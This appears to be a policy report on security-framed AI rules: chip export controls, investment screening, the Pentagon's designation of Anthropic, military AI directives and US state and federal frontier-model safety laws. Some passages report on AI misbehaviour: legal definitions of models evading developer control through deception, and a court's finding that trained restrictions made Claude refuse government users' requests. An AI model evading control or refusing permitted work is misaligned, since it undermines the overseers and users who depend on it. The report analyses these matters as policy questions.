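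The Biden administration used an exemption from ordinary rulemaking to restrict chips quickly, and the Trump administration used the same exemption to loosen the restrictions just as quickly. An agency that wants to make or repeal an ordinary regulation has to propose the change, answer objections and defend its reasons in court, which gives supporters of an existing regulation time to fight for it. Supporters of the chip controls had no such protection. Binding security rules can be undone as quickly as they were made, at least when they rest on this kind of delegated power.

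The January rule made the control less strict, but the control is still binding. Anyone who willfully ships an H200 to China without a license can go to prison. The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule went further, because it left a legal duty in place but removed the penalty in practice.

Officials also kept the security framing when the policy changed. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that national security required it to keep advanced chips away from China's military. In January 2026 it justified the sale of stronger chips by "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, without arguing that the danger it cited in 2022 had passed. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a press release that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This weighs against a simple version of the claim, because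 officials used the same framing to justify both restricting the chips and allowing their sale, so the framing can't explain how strict the rule was at any given time.

### November 2026: remote access and a scandal

A Chinese company can rent chips in a data center abroad and use them over the internet instead of importing them. An interim final rule of November 19, 2026, limits this. As Morrison Foerster explains, an exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H200 chips at 15,824 TPP each. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

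Data centers that already serve such customers at this scale have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal "contestable", so some companies may dispute whether they broke the law before November.

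A scandal probably explains the timing of the November rule better than its content. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had an undisclosed relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that the US government is investigating for smuggling chips to China. US officials say the executive had contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), described the rule as "long-awaited".

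### The bills in Congress

Some members of Congress have tried since 2025 to put chip controls into statute, where a president couldn't remove them by announcement. Four bills would do most of the work:

- The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate included it in its version of the defense bill in 2025, but the final bill left it out. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing.
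- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the next defense bill in July 2026, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported.
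- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether they have been diverted, such as location tracking or inspections. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026.
- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to computing power rented over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026. Negotiators have put similar language into the AI OVERWATCH Act, and the November rule already covers much of the same ground.

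Another bill, the MATCH Act, covers the machines that make chips. It would give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls on companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. When the Senate moved to add three of these measures to the defense bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

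On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the defense bill, whose final text was due within days. Scott opened Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's hearing the same morning with the words "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Banks told Huang there that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the earlier bill.

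In 2025, a bipartisan bill framed as a matter of national security failed after one company and the White House opposed it. In 2026, congressional leaders agreed to similar bills with the same framing. Something other than the framing must have changed the outcome, and the obvious candidates are the scandal and the evidence of smuggling.

Negotiation has also softened the bills. An earlier text would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The current text would require them to get American permission instead. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an earlier version had shorter deadlines. Rehman also objects that the bill would accept "periodic" inspections,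 because a smuggler could move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. This is a reasonable worry, although the department could choose location tracking instead. Nvidia has meanwhile said it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to run software that can track the chips for government audits.

### Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

The strongest evidence against the controls is that restricted chips still reach China. Huang had long denied that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's advanced chips into the country, but told the Senate in December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so this would be about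 a million chips of that class. Smuggling on anything like this scale makes it hard to treat the controls as a ban.

Chips sold legally also helped Chinese developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report. The model was competitive with leading American ones at the time. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to compensate for the slower links between chips.

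On the other hand, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Companies that smuggle chips or rent them abroad are also paying to get around a real obstacle. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled since the November rule, which suggests that Chinese demand for rented chips was large. The figure doesn't show how much computing power Chinese developers will lose, because delayed contracts may still go ahead under a license and SemiAnalysis expects some developers to move their training back to China.

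Beijing's own behavior is harder to explain. On December 12, 2025, four days after Trump announced the H200 sales, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By December 2026, according to Faisal, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s. If the Chinese government turns down chips that its companies want, it presumably values a market for domestic chipmakers more than the computing power it gives up. Critics of the controls would say they led it to do so, while supporters would answer that China was seeking independence in chips well before 2022.

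The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but nobody can measure the effect well, because the controls kept changing in strictness and there is no way to observe the past four years without them. The policy also had at least two aims, slowing China's military and keeping American companies ahead, and a chip sale can serve one while harming the other.

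### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a restricted model that runs in China. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

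Unlike the American chip rules, the Chinese controls began as a draft. Exporters already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, however, and must do so until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

American controls concentrate on chips, where the United States and its allies are ahead, while the Chinese draft covers the models themselves. In November, a month after China published the draft, the United States formally repealed its listed control on model weights, although in June the Commerce Department had used the 2018 Act to restrict an AI model by letter. Chinese developers release many of their best models openly, so the draft's effect depends heavily on how the ministry treats open releases. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simplified licensing for open-source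 exports, but the ministry could still refuse a license for a future model that it wanted to keep in China.

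## Investment screening and defense rules: whom the state binds

Investment screening restricts who may own or fund a company, whereas export controls restrict what it may sell. A government reviews an investment on security grounds and can forbid it or attach conditions. Inbound screening covers foreigners who want to buy into domestic companies, and outbound screening covers domestic investors who want to back companies abroad. Both have produced binding rules that affect AI developers, but the rules concern a developer's owners and backers, not the behavior of its models.

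### Inbound screening

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury. Since 1988 the president has been able to block a foreign takeover that threatens national security, but for three decades the committee could review only deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. In 2017 a bipartisan group of lawmakers argued that Chinese investors were avoiding review by buying smaller stakes. Congress responded with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, which extended reviews to minority stakes in companies with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the stake brings a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions.

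The 2018 law also made some filings compulsory. An investor generally has to notify the committee in advance if the company makes technology that would need an export license to reach the investor's country. Failing to file can cost $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Courts can't review a president's decision to block a deal, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2014 that the buyer must have a chance to answer the unclassified evidence.

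The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 took effect in January 2022. A buyer needs approval before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. A deal completed without approval is void, and the buyer risks a fine of up to 5 percent of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is greater. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years. The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

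A 2019 EU regulation let governments share information about foreign investments but didn't require them to screen those investments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) requires member states to make foreign investments in a list of sensitive fields subject to prior authorization, although each state still makes the final decision. Parliament approved it by 508 votes to 64, according to European Interest's *Parliament urges Commission to protect EU sensitive sectors from dangerous foreign investments*, and it applies from January 17, 2028. Since every member state already has some form of screening, according to A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, the common list is a bigger change than the requirement to screen.

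For AI, the list covers companies that research or develop general-purpose models suited to space or defense, or models with "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. Whether a foreigner needs permission to buy an AI company therefore depends partly on a category from a safety law.

The regulation's preamble justifies prior authorization on the ground that many risks "cannot be effectively mitigated after the completion of the foreign investments". EU lawmakers accepted this reasoning about ownership by a large majority. The same reasoning applies even when there is no adversary, and advocates of testing models before release use it because a developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights.

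### Outbound screening

In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The Treasury held two rounds of public comment before its rule took effect on January 2, 2025. An agency with a security mandate can evidently consult the public first, though the Commerce Department didn't for chips.

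The rule sorts investments in Chinese AI developers partly by training compute:

- An American may not invest in a developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. The rule also forbids investment in developers of AI meant for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use.
- An American who invests in a developer of a model trained with more than 10²³ operations has to notify the Treasury. So does one who backs AI intended for certain other uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

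DeepSeek's V3 model shows how the thresholds work. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token (a short piece of text). DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate for V3 is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On compute alone, an American investing in DeepSeek would have had to report the deal but could have gone ahead. A willful violation of the rules carries up to twenty years in prison.

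Congress took longer to act. Senators John Cornyn and Bob Casey proposed outbound screening in 2021. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a milder version that required only notification to the defense bill (NDAA). House negotiators removed it, partly because the chairman of the Financial Services Committee preferred sanctions on named companies. In December 2024 congressional leaders put a new version into a spending bill, then dropped it after Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked the whole package. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act became law as part of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025.

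Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* describes the Act's main purpose as giving the program its own statutory basis, so that it no longer depends entirely on executive orders. The Treasury has until March 13, 2027, to write new regulations, and the existing ones apply until then. The Act will extend the program to more technologies and, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains, to countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. It lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026), an article on Military.com.

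### Why the defense bill carried them

The NDAA suits such measures because it passes every year, while most bills never reach a final vote. White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes* describes the NDAA as a tool that Congress also uses for broader policy. The 2018 bill included the Export Control Reform Act, the new CFIUS law, and a ban on federal purchases of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

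A measure about a foreign adversary is easy to present as defense policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that Americans' savings had gone "to build up China's military and economy", as Kharon reported. This suggests that framing can matter just by helping sponsors get their text into a bill that is going to pass, even if it doesn't persuade anyone that the nation's survival is at stake, which securitization theory would require.

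Even so, the outbound investment rules failed in 2023 and 2024 with the same framing, once after winning 91 votes in the Senate. A measure needs the consent of a few committee chairs and party leaders to get into the defense bill, and any of them can block it even if it is a popular security measure.

### Bans on foreign AI

A government can also refuse to buy or use a product. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Texas banned the company's app from state devices, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government systems. Officials worried mainly that users' data would reach the Chinese government. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 went further, directing the Defense Department to exclude AI made by DeepSeek and certain other Chinese developers from its systems and from contractors' work for the department.

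A ban on contractors using DeepSeek's models binds them because they can lose their contracts for breaking it. It puts no duty on DeepSeek, and private citizens can keep using the models. The state also gives up little, because American developers offer substitutes.

### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, acted against an American developer using procurement powers written to guard against saboteurs and spies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail.

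American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, which is a safety argument. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that AI made possible forms of monitoring that existing law had not anticipated.

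On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he warned, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes:

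- Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. It defines the risk as one that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system.
- Section 4713 of Title 41, which dates from 2018, covers federal information technology more broadly. It refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to disrupt its use.

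Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war.

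On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a proper hearing and had no basis for treating it as a likely saboteur. Anthropic could not access or alter Claude once the department had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, the official who had called Anthropic hostile emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another vendor.

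A month later, two of the three appeals judges reached the opposite result under section 4713. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. On free speech, Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the May hearing she had seen no evidence of malice and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

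The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes and partly because they read the facts differently. Lin noted that the refusals the government stressed came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not the version made for national security users. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

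The appeals ruling matters beyond this contract because it makes a security rule less dependent on the presence of an adversary. If a supplier's openly stated limits can count as manipulation by "any person", the government can treat its safety measures as a national security risk. The tech trade group CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that this leaves contractors unsure what the government may consider a risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas's concern at the hearing was that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". That concern is about reliability, which Anthropic had also cited as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons.

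Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the best case for the department, arguing that a military can't easily plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason to change vendors, but a weaker reason to use a power meant to prevent sabotage, unless the department had grounds to think Anthropic would interfere with its systems.

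Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The section 4713 designation still stands, so the victory in California has not reopened defense contracts to Anthropic. Lin also cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

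### Rules for the military's own use

The Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain weapons that select and attack targets without further human action need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive doesn't ban any class of weapon, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Officers and officials have to follow the directive, but the department can rewrite it. Congress has required reports on changes to the directive and on the weapons approved under it, but has not made its standards law.

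Agreement on human control is widest for nuclear weapons. In the NDAA for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attached no penalty. A bipartisan 2023 bill, which did not pass, would have gone further by barring federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. That would have constrained officials, who can face discipline or even prosecution for spending money in ways Congress has forbidden.

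The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is explicitly not legally binding. It asks states to test their systems and to be able to shut down any that behave in unintended ways. An early version also committed states to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text dropped that commitment.

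Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Decisions require consensus, so any participating country can block a binding text, and the talks had not produced one by the end of 2025. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, to hold further consultations, but General Assembly resolutions don't bind states. The United States has generally argued that existing law on armed conflict is enough. That law binds militaries whatever weapon they use, but it doesn't require them to test an AI system in any particular way or keep a person in control of it.

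| Rule | Who must obey | Legal force | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS law of 2018 | Foreign investors and US companies | Statute | Fines; the president can block the deal |
| UK Act of 2021 | Buyers, including British ones | Statute | Void deal, fines, prison |
| EU regulation of 2026 | Member states; through them, foreign investors | Regulation, from 2028 | A state can prohibit or unwind a deal |
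| Outbound investment rule | US investors | Regulation, now with its own statute | Fines, prison |
| Supply chain designation | The supplier and defense contractors | Order under a statute | Exclusion from contracts |
| Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department staff | Internal order | Internal discipline |
| Nuclear policy statement, 2024 | The executive branch | Policy declared in a statute | None specified |
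| Political Declaration | Endorsing states | None | None |

### Binding others and binding oneself

The rules on investors and suppliers in this table carry penalties that someone outside the regulated group can impose, while the rules on the military's use of AI are either internal or unenforceable. The claim that states accept binding AI rules framed as security therefore holds mainly for duties on rivals, investors and suppliers, and much less for duties on the state itself.

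Governments have sometimes used security to argue against limits on the state. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Anthropic wanted a contract to restrict two military uses, and that the government rejected any restriction, citing national security. Hegseth had already issued a memo that contrasted "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. The usual argument is that a rival won't observe the same limit, so accepting it means giving up an advantage. The same threat is then used to justify both binding foreign buyers and leaving a state's own forces free. Civilian laws often reflect this reasoning. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

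Defense ministries probably resist outside limits partly because no institution likes to be bound, regardless of how supporters frame the limits. But militaries do sometimes accept binding limits. Most states have joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, and in 2015 Congress used the defense bill to confine American interrogators to the methods in an Army manual. Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war, had long argued that torture produced bad intelligence and put captured Americans at greater risk. Those are security arguments for limiting the state's own conduct. Supporters of binding rules on military AI could make a similar case, since an autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target may hit its own side.

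## Model safety rules in the United States: pledges, state laws and stalled bills

The federal government has relied mainly on company pledges to make frontier models safe, except for about fifteen months when an executive order required the largest developers to report on their models. California, New York and Illinois have since passed binding safety laws, which are evidence against the claim that governments resist such rules. But these laws mostly require disclosure, and stricter bills have stalled in Congress.

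### The pledges of 2023 and the reporting duty

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised President Biden that they would have internal and external experts test their models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect unreleased weights from theft. Eight more companies joined in September. The pledges covered both safety and security, and carried no penalty for breaking them.

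On October 30 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which went further by using the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that law in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry for national defense. One section lets the president demand information from companies, and anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The order used this power to make developers tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, who owned the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the models did in safety tests. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times what outsiders estimate GPT-4 required, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences.

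This duty is hard to classify as either security or safety. Its legal basis was a security statute, and protecting weights from theft is a security aim. But the order also counted a model as dangerous if it could evade human control through deception, which can happen without an adversary. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed rules, including quarterly reports, in September 2024. It argued that the defense industry would come to depend on such models and therefore needed them to be safe and reliable. Critics replied that Congress had written the Act to increase production, not to regulate products.

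A safety measure had become binding because a security law was available, but Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order as a burden on innovation, revoked it on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had finished its rule. As with the chip controls, a president could undo the duty as easily as another had created it. The duty was also modest, since it gave officials information but no power to stop a release.

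### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature tried to go further in 2024. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the weights and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Critical harms also included equally damaging crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. An outside auditor would check compliance every year.

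If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they matter to national security and American competitiveness. OpenAI therefore used security as an argument against a binding safety rule, although it accepted federal regulation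 in principle.

Many critics focused on the threshold. They worried that a measure based on training compute could capture routine development while missing smaller, more efficiently trained models with dangerous capabilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He still accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe.

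A smaller model might well be dangerous, as Newsom argued, but that supports adding a second test for coverage rather than leaving the largest models uncovered. His point about high-risk settings fits a medical chatbot better than a model that can help someone build a weapon, because the developer can't know in advance where such a person will use it.

### The state laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report's recommendations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and recorded that an earlier version had passed the state senate 37 to 0. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

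SB 53 applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state's emergency office of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers.

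Several of SB 1047's main requirements are missing from SB 53:

- the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk
- the ability to shut the model down completely
- the annual outside audit
- penalties that rise with the cost of training
- a requirement that operators of large computing clusters identify their customers

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as favoring transparency and disclosure over restrictions on what models can do. The state can punish a developer for breaking its own published framework, but the developer largely decides how strict that framework is.

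New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, as IAPP's *The new frontier* reports. The amended law dropped the ban, cut the fines and adopted most of SB 53's terms. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the two laws have the same scope, except that New York's covers only models with some connection to the state and exempts universities' academic research.

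| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations, and $100 million in cost | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duty | Prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
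| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Vetoed | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Illinois restored one of the missing requirements when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. According to ML Strategies, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. Its disclosure duties start on January 1, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

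The three laws are binding, and they are at least partly safety rules. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control and a model helping with weapons, so legislators were thinking about enemies as well as accidents.

The California and New York laws come close to a test of whether framing matters. In each state, the sponsors kept roughly the same account of the danger but weakened the duties, and a governor who had rejected or held up the stronger text signed the weaker one. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more than whether sponsors called the rule safety or security. But other things changed too. The expert report made it politically easier for Newsom to sign SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before he signed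 it.

### The attempt to override the states

A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year halt on state AI regulation to a large tax and spending bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. House leaders then considered adding the halt to the annual defense bill, which had carried many security measures, but gave up on that too.

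Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. It also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules but spare certain subjects, such as child safety. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later. The order justified a single, light national policy partly by arguing that leadership in AI would strengthen national security, an argument that can also support binding rules on chips even as it is used to oppose them on models.

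In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" (IAPP, *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). Most of the administration's objections have concerned cost, fragmentation and the race with China, and it has seldom argued that accidents don't matter.

### The federal bills of 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the main attempt to combine federal safety rules with preemption. On June 4 they and four colleagues released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft. It offered developers a three-year block on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, frontier developers would face federal requirements, including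 review by licensed outside bodies. The draft would also give the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models a basis in statute.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft bill. The House Democrats' commission on AI also objected, saying the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, 2026). In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on the most advanced models.

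| Bill | Main duty | Enforcer | Main justification | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Risk frameworks and outside review | Mainly the Commerce Department | Safety, with one national standard | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Discussion draft; narrower bill introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | The same, plus obedience to emergency orders | Commerce; federal and state attorneys general | Safety | The same six | Sent to two House committees; not law |
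| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut a model down | Department of Homeland Security | Safety, with security arguments from some supporters | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced in July; not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Take part in federal testing before release | Energy Department | Mixed | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | In committee since September 2025; not law |
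| American AI Security Act | Give the National Security Agency access before release | National Security Agency | Security | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Introduced in September; not law |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these. It borrows SB 53's compute threshold and the 50-person and $1 billion limits in its definition of catastrophic risk, then adds duties as developers get larger:

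- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents.
- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a risk framework and pay for an annual audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This body would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, and not just whether it had followed its own framework.

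Precautions count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would be hard to apply because a verifier would have to compare a forecast of the model's economic value with the probability that the model will escape control, which nobody has a reliable way to estimate.

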